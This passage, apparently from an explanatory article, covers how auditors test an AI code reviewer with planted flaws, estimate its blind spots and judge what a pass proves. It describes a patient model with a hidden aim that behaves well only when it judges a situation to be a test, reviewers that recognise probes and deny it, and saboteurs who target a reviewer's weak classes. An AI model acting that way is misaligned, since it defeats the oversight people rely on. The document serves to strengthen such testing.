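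If this reasoning is sound, a patient model would behave well in every situation that a tester has the resources to stage and misbehave only in the others. Those would tend to have the highest stakes, since important work usually involves a lot of real information. The model's perfect test record would therefore be no evidence about how it behaves when the stakes are highest.

The argument is a serious problem for some tests, but an honest reviewer has no reason to care what a test cost. The argument applies only to a model that has a hidden aim, plans ahead and is willing to wait.

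How hard it is to make a test realistic also depends on who runs it. An outside evaluator might have to invent a whole company, but a company's own auditors can put a flawed change into a real project. The history, customers and other engineers are all genuine, so the auditors only have to fake the change. This makes code review one of the easier kinds of oversight to test realistically. Staging an attempt to take over the company's servers would be much harder, because the consequences would have to look real as well.

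A model's estimate of what a test would cost to fake can also be wrong, because the model may lack information about how much its owner is willing to spend or about newer AI tools that have made convincing forgeries much cheaper. Auditors can also save real situations and replay them later, as long as nothing in the replay reveals that time has passed. A model may still be able to identify real work under these conditions, but its estimate will be less reliable.

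The company can also give the reviewer less information, which makes a realistic test easier to build. The National Commission on Forensic Science says that blind tests of human examiners are easier to run in laboratories where a case manager gives examiners only the information they need, because the quality team has less to invent. But the company must apply the same restriction in ordinary work. If the reviewer can search the internet on normal days but not in tests, it can tell from having access that the work is real. A reviewer that can't see the wider project will also miss flaws that depend on it.

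### Hiding 60 changes

Houston aimed for blind cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework. This is a reasonable upper limit for the auditors to start from, although nobody derived it from an experiment on recognition. If the reviewer handles 100 ordinary changes a day, five probes a day would get through all 60 in 12 days. One a day would keep flaws rarer and draw less attention, but it would take two months, and the company might replace the reviewer's model before the test ended. The rate matters most for human reviewers and for AI reviewers that remember earlier changes. If an AI reviewer sees each change in a new session, the auditors can safely send probes faster, as long as the engineers who receive its flags don't notice a pattern.

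The auditors should write the test's sound changes in the same way as the flawed ones and submit them from the same accounts. A reviewer that recognises the auditors' work then still has to determine whether it is flawed. The sound changes can also show whether the reviewer recognises planted work. If it flags 15% of the planted sound changes but only 3% of similar ordinary ones, it is probably reacting to something other than the code.

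Each probe should be new to the reviewer, and the auditors shouldn't reuse a template, an author or an unusual turn of phrase. A classifier that sorts planted flaws from natural ones can help find giveaways in the code, but its input should also include submission times, account histories and other context. New materials make it harder to keep the difficulty constant, as TSA's 80 teams showed. One small group should therefore build or check all the probes, and test their difficulty on other reviewers that won't pass them on to the company whose model is being tested.

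As few people as possible should know about the test. In threat-led tests of banks, the defenders aren't told, and the engineers who handle the reviewer's flags shouldn't be either. Someone has to stop planted flaws from going live if the reviewer approves them, most safely through a check that comes after the reviewer's decision and that the reviewer can't see. The engineers whose accounts the auditors borrow must also know, for the same reason that Houston tells its police officers. If the reviewer asks why a change was necessary, a puzzled reply from its supposed author would reveal the test.

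After the reviewer has given all its verdicts, the auditors should ask it which changes it thought were tests and why. They need to ask about ordinary changes as well, because a reviewer that suspects everything will also name every probe. Suppose it names 20 of the 60 probes and 6 of 60 ordinary changes. It can evidently tell them apart to some extent, so the auditors should calculate its detection rate separately for the probes it named and the ones it didn't:

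| | Probes | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named as tests | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Not named | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| All | 60 | 45 | 75% |

The 65% is probably closer to the reviewer's everyday performance, but the auditors shouldn't simply discard the other 20 results. Clumsy flaws may be easier to catch as well as easier to recognise as tests, so recognition may explain only part of the difference.

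People may need a reason to answer honestly, and a small reward like Houston's seems to work. If the reviewer is an AI, the auditors can ask a copy of each session after the verdict, so that the question doesn't make the reviewer suspicious of later changes. They should also look for mentions of testing in the reviewer's written reasoning. A model with something to hide could deny having noticed anything, so the auditors should give the same changes to a different model and ask it to pick out the probes. If it can do this easily, they should assume the reviewer can too.

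## Estimating the blind spots the probes miss

The auditors may have tried hard and produced 60 difficult, well-disguised changes that are all of one kind. Suppose each change adds a faulty line of code. The reviewer could catch all 60 and still miss every change that leaves out something necessary, such as a permission check on a new page. This would be a blind spot, a class of failures that an overseer reliably misses, and more probes of the same kind would not reveal it, however difficult they were.

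Auditors can find the gaps in their own set of probes and roughly estimate how much their search has left undiscovered, but no method can list the classes of failure that nobody has thought of.

### A table of classes and difficulty levels

The auditors can start with a table that has a row for each class of flaw and a column for each level of difficulty, using measured difficulty rather than the author's opinion. Each cell gives the number of flaws the reviewer caught and the number the auditors planted. The 60 changes might produce this result:

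| Class of flaw | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 | 12 of 15 |
| Data handling | 5 of 5 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| Changes that span several files | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | none planted |
| Something left out | 2 of 2 | none planted | none planted |

The reviewer caught 53 of the 60 planted flaws (88%) and 17 of the 22 hard ones (77%). These figures are correct for this set of probes, but a reader would probably take them to describe flaws in general. Half of the probes were about access control, none of the hard flaws spanned several files, and the only two flaws of omission were easy.

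Dividing the probes equally would put only five in each cell. A reviewer with an even chance of catching each flaw in a cell would catch all five about 3% of the time, so five probes are enough to expose a poor reviewer but not to tell a good one from an excellent one. If the auditors can't run more, they should concentrate on the cells where a missed flaw would do the most damage and those the author in their adversary model would be likely to choose.

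Zubeldia and colleagues filled such a table almost evenly when they planted errors in scientific papers. Each paper received one error of each type at each severity, except one, which had too few equations for mathematical errors. The table below gives average detection rates on the astrophysics papers for the ten reviewers that caught a meaningful number of errors.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
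|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
| General | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |

These reviewers missed most of the citation errors at every severity, but the 45% average of the twelve cells doesn't show this. If the team had left out the citation row, the average would have risen to 55% and the reviewers would have looked better. A missing row is therefore worse than an empty cell, because the auditors can at least see that a cell is empty.

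The rows usually come from an existing list. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on involving the public in red teaming, explains that AI red teams try to cover a system's whole "harm surface" and organise the work with detailed risk classifications. It adds that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. A company can add its own past incidents and the aims in its adversary model, but the list will still be limited to what people have seen or imagined.

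### A hundred errors in psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with Anthropic's Claude to list 62 categories of error in experimental psychology, from faulty statistics to unsupported claims about cause and effect. The benchmark consists of 100 errors, ten in each of ten published papers. Despite the long list of categories, there was still a class of errors that no system could reliably find.

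The first version was useless for comparing systems because its errors were so basic that AI models caught nearly all of them. To make the errors harder to catch, Litvak began deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The deletions included a statistical transformation that one paper's analysis required and the sentence explaining how another paper's main measurement was calculated.

The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. The general-purpose models caught 91 between them, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors. Combining systems helped because they caught different errors, so auditors looking for blind spots should spend their money on different reviewers rather than on repeated runs of one.

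All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about registering the study in advance and about reporting all measures and exclusions. Without them, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. A careful human reviewer might ask about the missing statements.

Litvak knew about these seven misses only because the errors were planted. A common alternative is to pool the findings of several AI reviewers and treat them as the list of real errors. By that standard, GPT-5.5 would have scored 71 out of 93, or 76%, and the results would not have included the seven misses.

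Litvak spot-checked the benchmark's errors rather than verifying all 100, so some of the seven might be details that a good reviewer could reasonably ignore. The 100 errors are spread over 62 categories, so most categories can have only one or two, which is too few to estimate a detection rate for each. Litvak also did not measure false positives, which would accumulate if the eleven systems were combined. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers at its high reasoning setting, and nobody knows how many of those that matched no planted error were correct.

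No one knows how common each category is in real papers, either. Litvak suggests estimating this from how many errors of each type AI reviewers find and how often they miss that type. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type and find three such errors in a sample of real papers, the sample probably contains about 30. But the method can't produce an estimate for the errors that matter most here, those that reviewers never catch when planted, because reviewers will find none of them in the real papers either.

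The auditors of the code reviewer should at least include a row for omissions. They could take sound changes and delete one necessary element from each, such as a permission check, a limit on file size or a line that records who did what. To find these flaws, a reviewer has to know what the change should have contained, because there is no suspicious line to notice.

### What the overlap between two teams reveals

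If two teams attack the same reviewer separately, auditors can use the overlap between the teams' findings to estimate how many weaknesses both teams missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the first team finds 20 ways to defeat the reviewer and the second finds 15, of which six are on the first team's list. The second team has found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the weaknesses, its 15 must be 30% of the total, which is therefore 50:

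20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Between them, the teams know 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 weaknesses, so about 21 of the estimated 50 remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough because it is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With four shared weaknesses, the estimated total would be 75, and with eight it would be about 38. With none, the formula would give no estimate. The auditors also have to decide when two findings count as the same weakness, preferably before they see how many match.

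A more serious problem is that teams with similar habits find many of the same weaknesses, which makes the estimated total too low. Suppose the reviewer has 120 weaknesses, but both teams look only among the 50 that an ordinary security course would bring to mind. If they search those 50 independently and find 20 and 15, they will share six on average. An overlap of six gives an estimate of 50, which leaves out the other 70 weaknesses. Teams with opposite specialities share few findings, which makes the estimate too high.

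The study by Zubeldia and colleagues allows a check on real data, because the team knew how many errors it had planted. On the astrophysics papers, the team's own system, Skepthical, caught 125 of the 177 errors, and Claude Code with the long instructions caught 108. The correlation between their results implies that both caught the same 87. These three counts alone give an estimated total of 125 × 108 / 87, or about 155 errors. Together the systems found 146 different errors, so the estimate leaves nine that neither caught, but the actual number was 31.

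Much of the shortfall seems to come from mixing easy and hard types of error. Both systems were good at finding wrong numbers and bad at finding wrong citations, so they agreed more often than two independent systems would. Separate estimates for these types are much closer to the truth:

| Type of error | Skepthical caught | Claude Code caught | Both caught | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
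| Numbers | 36 | 41 | 33 | 45 | 45 |
| Citations | 21 | 12 | 6 | 42 | 45 |
| All four types together | 125 | 108 | 87 | 155 | 177 |

So the auditors should estimate the number of flaws in each class separately and add the results, provided that the overlaps aren't too small. Two quite different systems did well here, and teams that think alike would do worse. Estimating by class can't help with a class that both teams overlook. If the auditors had used two of Litvak's systems to estimate the number of omissions, the seven omissions that every system missed would have been on neither list.

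### The chance that the next attempt finds something new

With one team, the auditors can count how often each type of failure came up. If the team keeps finding the same few types, it has probably found most of what its method can find. If many types have come up only once, it has probably missed others.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new type of failure. If the team makes 400 attempts and eight types of failure occur exactly once, that chance is about 8 / 400, or 2%. The reasoning is that any of the 400 attempts could equally well have come last. The last attempt reveals a new type only if no other attempt produced the same type, which is true of eight of the 400.

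A 2% chance per attempt is less comforting than it sounds. An author who searches in the same way and makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of finding at least one new type of failure. The estimate itself is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a formal guarantee for it. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true value by no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

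where N is the number of attempts and ln is the natural logarithm. For 400 attempts and 95% confidence, this comes to about 26 percentage points, so the auditors could guarantee only that the chance is below about 28%. The guarantee holds however common or rare the different types are, and the usual error is much smaller. But an auditor who needed a guarantee to within one percentage point would have to make about 257,000 attempts.

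In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these methods to fuzzers by treating a fuzzer's altered inputs as animals and their routes through the program as species. Testers could then use the statistics that ecologists had developed for counting species in a forest. In one experiment, the fuzzer AFL spent a week testing libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 routes had come up exactly once, which gives a chance of about seven in a million that the next input would take a new route. After 24 hours the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

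AFL never crashed the program. Because Böhme counted any crash as a new species, the same figure is an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this use of the method for testers who have found no errors. The auditors could do the same if their reviewer flagged all 400 flaws. Counting only types of failure would give zero divided by 400, which is far too low. They could instead sort all 400 attempts by the kind of flaw each contained and count any miss as a new kind. If eight kinds had come up exactly once, the upper limit on the chance of a miss on the next attempt would be 8 divided by 400, or about 2%.

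Böhme also used a related formula, known as Chao1, to estimate how many routes there were in total. It adds to the number already found roughly

f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number of routes seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After a day, 95 routes had come up once and 42 twice, which implies about 107 undiscovered routes. AFL had found about 5,100 by then, so the estimated total was about 5,200 and the search seemed to be 98% complete. By the end of the week, however, AFL had found 5,392. The estimate was useful for deciding whether to continue, but the true total was higher than it suggested.

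Forecasts can also go wrong because the search changes direction. Ten minutes into the test, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's formula predicted 71.7% after another five minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%. AFL builds new inputs from old ones that reached something new, so one lucky input can lead it to a large part of the program. Similarly, a hostile author who gets one flaw past the reviewer may learn from it how to write many others like it.

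**The estimate applies only to the tester's way of searching.** Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL could have generated. If the auditors' team made its 400 attempts in the company's web code, the 2% doesn't apply to an author who works on database scripts. A saboteur has good reason to search differently from the testers, particularly if the company has published its testing method. Testers can also lower the estimate without learning anything by resubmitting variations of flaws that have already worked, which turns types seen once into types seen twice.

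The estimate also depends on how the auditors define a type of failure. If they describe each failure in enough detail, every one will be unique and the search will appear to have barely started, whereas if they put all failures into one class called "bugs", it will appear finished. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Good–Turing on text that AI models produce, and treats its results as upper limits because it may count two wordings of the same idea as different types.

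*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much the definition of a type can matter, using data from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. Sorting the data by activity gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of the movement raised it to 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the activity belonged to types with fewer than five examples. The auditors should therefore write down what counts as a type before the test begins, and might report the estimate for both a coarse and a fine division.

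### Small faults planted by the thousand

Software engineers have a similar problem with the automatic tests they run on their programs. A set of tests may pass because the program is sound or because the tests miss its faults. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program and puts one small fault in each, for example by changing "greater than" to "less than" or deleting a line. The tool then runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these faulty copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test.

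Mutation testing is an oversight test in which the overseer is a set of automatic tests. It makes small changes to a program, meant to introduce faults, and checks whether the tests catch them. The changes are easy to make, but some are not faults, because the program still behaves exactly as before. No general procedure can identify every such case.

*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) describes the two hypotheses behind mutation testing, which engineers give as reasons to expect small faults to be informative. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so their mistakes should be small. The second is that tests that catch simple faults should also catch the complicated faults made up of them. Neither assumption is safe when the programmer is a saboteur, who is competent but wants the program to be wrong.

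Even for honest mistakes, the second assumption is only partly true. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults in five large Java programs, along with 230,000 mutants. For each real fault, they took the developers' tests and added the one test that exposed it. They then checked whether the added test also caught mutants that the developers' tests had missed. If it did, an engineer trying to raise the mutation score would have had a reason to write a test like it.

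This worked for 262 of the real faults, or 73%. Another 32 would have needed better rules for making mutants, such as one that swaps two inputs of the same type. The team could find no suitable rule for the remaining 63. In 37 of these, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and the repair meant changing or rewriting it. No small change to a correct program produces that kind of mistake. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) similarly warns that standard mutants may over-represent simple errors in arithmetic or logic.

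Just and colleagues also found that sets of tests with higher mutation scores caught more real faults. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) attributed most of this to size, since a larger set of tests catches more mutants and more real faults. Most of the correlations they measured were between 0.35 and 0.75, but these fell to about 0.05 to 0.20 when they compared sets of the same size. Most real faults had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but only about 1% of all mutants resembled the real fault even moderately, and the rest mostly added noise to the score.

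The method was still useful for test sets with the highest mutation scores. For the real faults where mutation score made a clear difference, the top-scoring 10% of test sets detected the fault more often than random sets of the same size, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java programs and 46 in C programs. Mutants seem to be more useful for finding what to improve in a set of tests than for measuring how good it already is.

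AI models have made the planted faults more realistic. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) found that two methods based on language models consistently beat the rule-based ones at producing faults that the tests for real bugs would also catch. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), Wang, Deng and colleagues improved on both methods by finding a past bug in similar code and asking a model to imitate it. In one example, the past bug was a mix-up between a table's rows and columns, and the model planted the same mistake in a different program.

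For 92.6% of 1,991 real Java bugs, the tests that exposed the bug also caught one of the new method's planted faults, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for the two earlier methods. But planted and real faults were only 38% similar on average, on a scale where 100% means that exactly the same tests fail.

The auditors could use mutation testing on their reviewer by planting thousands of small faults and reading the ones it misses. If 40 misses all involve the order of two operations, that pattern is a candidate for a new row in their table. They should be more careful with the overall score, which may overstate how well the reviewer catches natural bugs. Mahmud's planted bugs in chip designs were mutants of this kind, and AI reviewers missed fewer of them than of the natural bugs in the same designs.

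### Looking for blind spots directly

Auditors can sometimes find a blind spot by checking what the reviewer never examined. Zubeldia and colleagues did this for Skepthical, which has separate modules for checking citations and numbers. Each module first selects statements from the paper and then verifies them. When the numbers module missed a planted error, it was because it had never selected the statement. This was also the main reason the citation module failed. An auditor who saw only the final reviews might have concluded that the modules were bad at verifying statements, and tried to fix that step instead of the selection step.

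The auditors could record which files the code reviewer opens before each verdict. If it almost never opens the settings that control how the software is built, they should plant flaws there.

They can also compare their probes with the company's real work. Pal and colleagues define blind-spot mass as the share of real use that belongs to types with fewer than some minimum number of examples. Suppose the company sets the minimum at five probes and finds this:

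| Area of the code | Share of real changes | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 55% | 35 |
| Payments | 20% | 18 |
| Database scripts | 15% | 4 |
| Build settings | 10% | 3 |

The blind-spot mass is 25%, and database scripts account for most of it. The auditors have hardly tested the reviewer on these scripts, so the figure doesn't show that it checks them badly. To catch ordinary mistakes, the auditors should probably add probes there first. But a saboteur can choose an area that accounts for very few real changes. Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each type by the consequences of failure, which would move build settings up the list if a flaw there could affect every product.

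A more active approach is to let an AI model search for failures. The system in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) generates and refines prompts under a fixed budget and validates each failure it reports. It counts how many different failures it finds per unit of time and how many of six threat categories they cover. It also measures how much each failure differs from known examples, whether the failure can be repeated, and how often human experts reject the reported failures. These measures would help auditors tell whether a search found many distinct weaknesses or kept finding the same one.

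To look for new classes of misses, the auditors should reward the searching model for finding confirmed misses unlike the previous ones. People should then read the misses and try to explain what they have in common. People defined the six categories in that system, so its coverage score can't reveal a seventh, but its novelty score might if the search happens to find a miss that fits none of the six.

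### What a certificate can honestly state

Companies and regulators will want a certificate based on these results. Auditors can name the failure classes they tested, report the result for each, and estimate what they missed, stating the assumptions behind those estimates. But they can't certify that the reviewer has no other blind spots, because these methods give no information about a failure class that no tester, past incident or search has revealed.

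The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that red teams had already failed to find various faults in general-purpose AI models and can miss harms that arise only when many people use a system. Even a class on the list may be impossible to certify by counting if its failures are rare enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of tests for AI models and found them adequate for harms that occur often but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

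An honest certificate for the code reviewer might read like this:

> We tested version 4 of the reviewer on 60 flawed changes in four classes, and it caught 53. The attached table gives the results by class and difficulty, and shows three combinations we did not test. Two teams found 29 ways to get a flaw past the reviewer. If they searched independently and all weaknesses were equally easy to find, about 21 more remain. The teams have similar training, so the true number is probably higher. In a separate series of 400 attempts, eight types of failure occurred exactly once, so another attempt by the same method would have about a 2% chance of revealing a new type. This figure does not apply to an author who uses a different method. We do not know how well the reviewer catches flaws outside the four classes.

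A buyer deciding whether to rely on the reviewer needs the last sentence, even if the company doesn't like it. The auditors should publish the list of classes so that others can point out what is missing, but keep the probes secret. Litvak published the psychology errors even though this made them useless as a test, reasoning that the method mattered more than that set and that anyone could repeat it with ten new papers.

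The certificate also has to name the reviewer's version, because changing its model or instructions can create new blind spots. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends repeating red-team exercises in cycles, especially after a structural change to the system. If an incident reveals a new class of flaw between cycles, the auditors should add a row for it to the table, write probes for it and tell everyone who holds the old certificate that the reviewer was never tested on it.

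## Calculating what a pass supports

The reviewer in the opening example caught all 60 of the auditors' flawed changes. Suppose the auditors drew those changes at random from a large pool, and the reviewer would miss a share *m* of that pool. A perfect score makes large values of *m* implausible, but it doesn't prove that *m* is zero.

### An upper bound on the miss rate

The reviewer catches any one flaw with probability 1 − *m*, so it catches all 60 with probability (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. If it misses 10% of the pool, it will score 60 out of 60 in only about one test in 550. If it misses 1%, it will do so in 55% of tests. Statisticians usually rule out every value of *m* that would produce such a good score less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − *m*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so

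m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for side effects that have not yet appeared in a small medical trial. Auditors who always calculate the bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of tests.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut that divides three by the number of probes, which here gives 5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *m* is close to −*m* when *m* is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication.

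| Probes, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. The reviewer's accuracy on these 60 flaws is exactly 100%, and the 4.9% bound applies only to the pool. But nobody drew the 60 flaws at random. If two engineers wrote them in a week, the pool is the flaws those engineers would write in such a week, and a saboteur's flaws may be nothing like them.

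Kaur points out that a clean result on one kind of case puts no limit on failures in the other unless some assumption links the two. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still be close to what real attackers write.

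A loophole in the test can also make the bound meaningless. NIST describes AI agents that were supposed to fix old bugs but instead searched the project's history for information about its later state. If the auditors replay old bugs and the reviewer can read the later repairs, a score of 60 out of 60 may show only that the reviewer can look up answers.

### Strong and weak reviewers

The upper bound doesn't depend on how hard the probes are, so 60 glaring flaws give the same 4.9% as 60 subtle ones. A likelihood ratio, which does account for difficulty, is the probability of the result if one claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true.

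Suppose a strong reviewer catches 99% of easy probes and a weak one catches 95%. Catching 60 easy probes in a row then favours the reviewer being strong by (0.99 / 0.95)⁶⁰, or about 12 to 1. Suppose also that the strong reviewer catches 80% of hard probes and the weak one catches 30%. Catching five hard probes in a row then favours the reviewer being strong by (0.8 / 0.3)⁵, or about 135 to 1.

| Result | Chance for the strong reviewer | Chance for the weak reviewer | Odds favouring "strong" |
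|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 easy probes | 55% | 4.6% | 12 to 1 |
| 5 of 5 hard probes | 33% | 0.24% | 135 to 1 |
| 4 of 5 hard probes | 41% | 2.8% | 14 to 1 |
| 3 of 5 hard probes | 20% | 13% | 1.5 to 1 |

A reviewer that misses one of five hard probes therefore has slightly better evidence in its favour than one with a perfect score on 60 easy ones. (Item response theory favours probes near the reviewer's level for the same reason.)

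The company can decide how much evidence it needs by comparing how bad its possible mistakes would be. Suppose relying on a weak reviewer would be 100 times as bad as rejecting a strong one, and the reviewer seems equally likely to be either before the test. Under a rule Kaur derives, the test result should then be at least 100 times as likely from a strong reviewer as from a weak one. Catching five hard probes in a row would be enough. With easy probes, the reviewer would have to catch 112 in a row, which even a strong reviewer would manage only about a third of the time.

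The same calculation works for a red team's whole attack. In one of Kaur's examples, the attackers would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If they fail, the result favours "acceptable" by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1. But if they would also succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable system, their failure favours "acceptable" by only 0.15 / 0.1, or 1.5 to 1. Attackers who beat nearly everyone are good at finding weaknesses, but their results do little to distinguish adequate reviewers from inadequate ones.

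To use this method, the auditors need both success rates. They can measure the rate against inadequate reviewers on the copies they deliberately damaged to check their test designers. The rate against adequate reviewers is harder to find, because they would need a reviewer they already knew to be adequate. If they can't measure this rate, Kaur advises using a high estimate so that they don't overstate the evidence.

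### Probes that succeed or fail together

These calculations multiply the probabilities for separate probes, which is valid only if the probes are independent. If the auditors made all 60 changes from six templates, a reviewer that recognises one change from a template will probably recognise the other nine. A standard correction for the number of probes is

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

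where n is the number of probes, k is the number in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation within a group. With six groups of ten easy probes, it gives these rough results:

| Correlation within a template | Effective number of probes | Upper bound on the miss rate | Odds favouring "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% | 12 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% | 3.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% | 1.6 to 1 |
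| 1 | 6 | 39% | 1.3 to 1 |

Kaur recommends using this correction only as an approximation, and using a statistical model of the groups to get a formal bound. Hard probes need the same care, because a designer who finds one good trick tends to reuse it. If all five hard flaws rely on the same trick, the evidence could fall from 135:1 to as little as 2.7:1.

Attempts that build on one another are not independent trials either. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends 100 prompts and adjusts each after seeing the previous reply has run one trial. If the auditors choose ten aims and allow six attempts at each, they should count at most ten trials, although each trial may be much more informative than a single fixed probe.

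### Severe testing

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2025) argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Mayo calls that probability the test's severity. This principle is the reason to ask how a worse reviewer would have done on the same 60 changes.

The severity is about 95% for the claim that the reviewer misses less than 5% of the pool, because a reviewer with a 5% miss rate would miss at least one of the 60 flaws in about 95% of tests. The severity falls to 70% for a miss rate below 2% and to 45% for one below 1%. Mayo recommends also reporting at least one claim that the data do not support. The auditors could report that the reviewer probably misses less than 5% of flaws like these, but that the test does not support a claim of less than 1%.

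A pass gives much less support to the claim that the reviewer would stop a capable author. A third reviewer might catch 99% of easy flaws but hardly any designed to escape it. It would score 60 out of 60 on easy probes 55% of the time, just as often as the strong reviewer. So although a pass favours the strong reviewer over the weak one by 12 to 1, it is no evidence for the strong reviewer over this third one.

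Mayo warns against this kind of comparison, where the two hypotheses leave out other possibilities. Seeing one white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it does little to rule out that 30% or 60% of swans are white. Before quoting 12 to 1, the auditors should look for any other kind of reviewer that would have passed.

### The Bayesian reading

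A Bayesian calculation starts with odds based on what was known before the test and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. If only one reviewer in ten is strong, the starting odds are 1 to 9. Sixty easy passes raise the probability that a given reviewer is strong from 10% to about 57%, and five hard passes raise it to about 94%. Severity uses no starting odds, so it can't give the probability that a claim is true.

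When a test finds no failures, the estimated miss rate depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, and recommend using whatever information is available. If every miss rate is assumed equally likely in advance, the expected rate after 60 catches and no misses is 1.6%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral assumption, gives 0.8%. The auditors know that the best AI reviewer in the study by Yang and colleagues missed 28% of real bugs. If they give that result the same weight as ten earlier probes, the expected rate becomes 4%.

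The two approaches often give similar numbers. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), the data scientist Corey Yanofsky observes that severity equals a Bayesian probability in the standard examples Mayo has used. Here, a Bayesian who starts out considering every miss rate equally likely can be 95% sure that the true rate is below 4.8%, close to the 4.9% bound.

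They disagree about whether how the auditors ran the test affects the evidence once the results are in. Suppose the auditors submit one probe at a time and stop as soon as the results favour "strong" by 10 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the same as if they had planned that number of probes from the start, but Mayo also wants to know how often this procedure would make a weak reviewer look strong. If the auditors fixed the two detection rates in advance, a weak reviewer has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10 to 1. That chance could be much higher if they decided which probes to count after seeing the results.

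van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, accept that the likelihood ratio ignores such things and argue that severity belongs in the design of the test. Researchers should choose competing claims that make clearly different predictions, and a test that will probably produce strong evidence and rarely mislead. If the reviewer really is strong, 60 easy probes will favour "strong" by a typical 4 to 1, and five hard ones by 14 to 1 (averaging the logarithms of the ratios over every possible score). The auditors can work this out before they write a single flaw.

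For an oversight test, Mayo's worry about missing alternatives probably matters more than the dispute over stopping. A company can publish its plan in advance, but it can easily overlook the possibility of a reviewer that is good at everything in the test and bad at something else.

### An adversary who chooses

Suppose 90% of possible flaws are of a kind that the reviewer catches 99% of the time, and the other 10% are of a kind that it catches 40% of the time. Its average detection rate is

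0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 40% = 93.1%

This average applies to an author who makes mistakes at random. If such an author submits three flaws, at least one will get through 19% of the time. An author who knows which kind the reviewer finds hard will submit only that kind, and the reviewer will catch each one 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of three independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

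The figure for most hostile authors would probably fall between 19% and 94%, depending on how much they know about the reviewer. The company should choose which figure to use based on its adversary model.

The auditors could miss this weakness. If they planted 60 flaws of the common kind, the reviewer would catch all 60 in 55% of tests. A representative sample would contain only about six flaws of the hard kind, too few to measure well how often the reviewer catches them. If the company is worried about an adversary, the auditors should plant a larger share of the hard kind than occurs among ordinary flaws and report that result separately. If they test many kinds, the lowest score may be partly due to chance, so they should retest that kind with new probes before quoting its rate.

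More attempts also give the reviewer more chances to catch the author. The reviewer catches at least one of the same three hard flaws 78% of the time, which might deter the author if the company treats suspicious flaws as possible sabotage.

### How AI safety cases use test results

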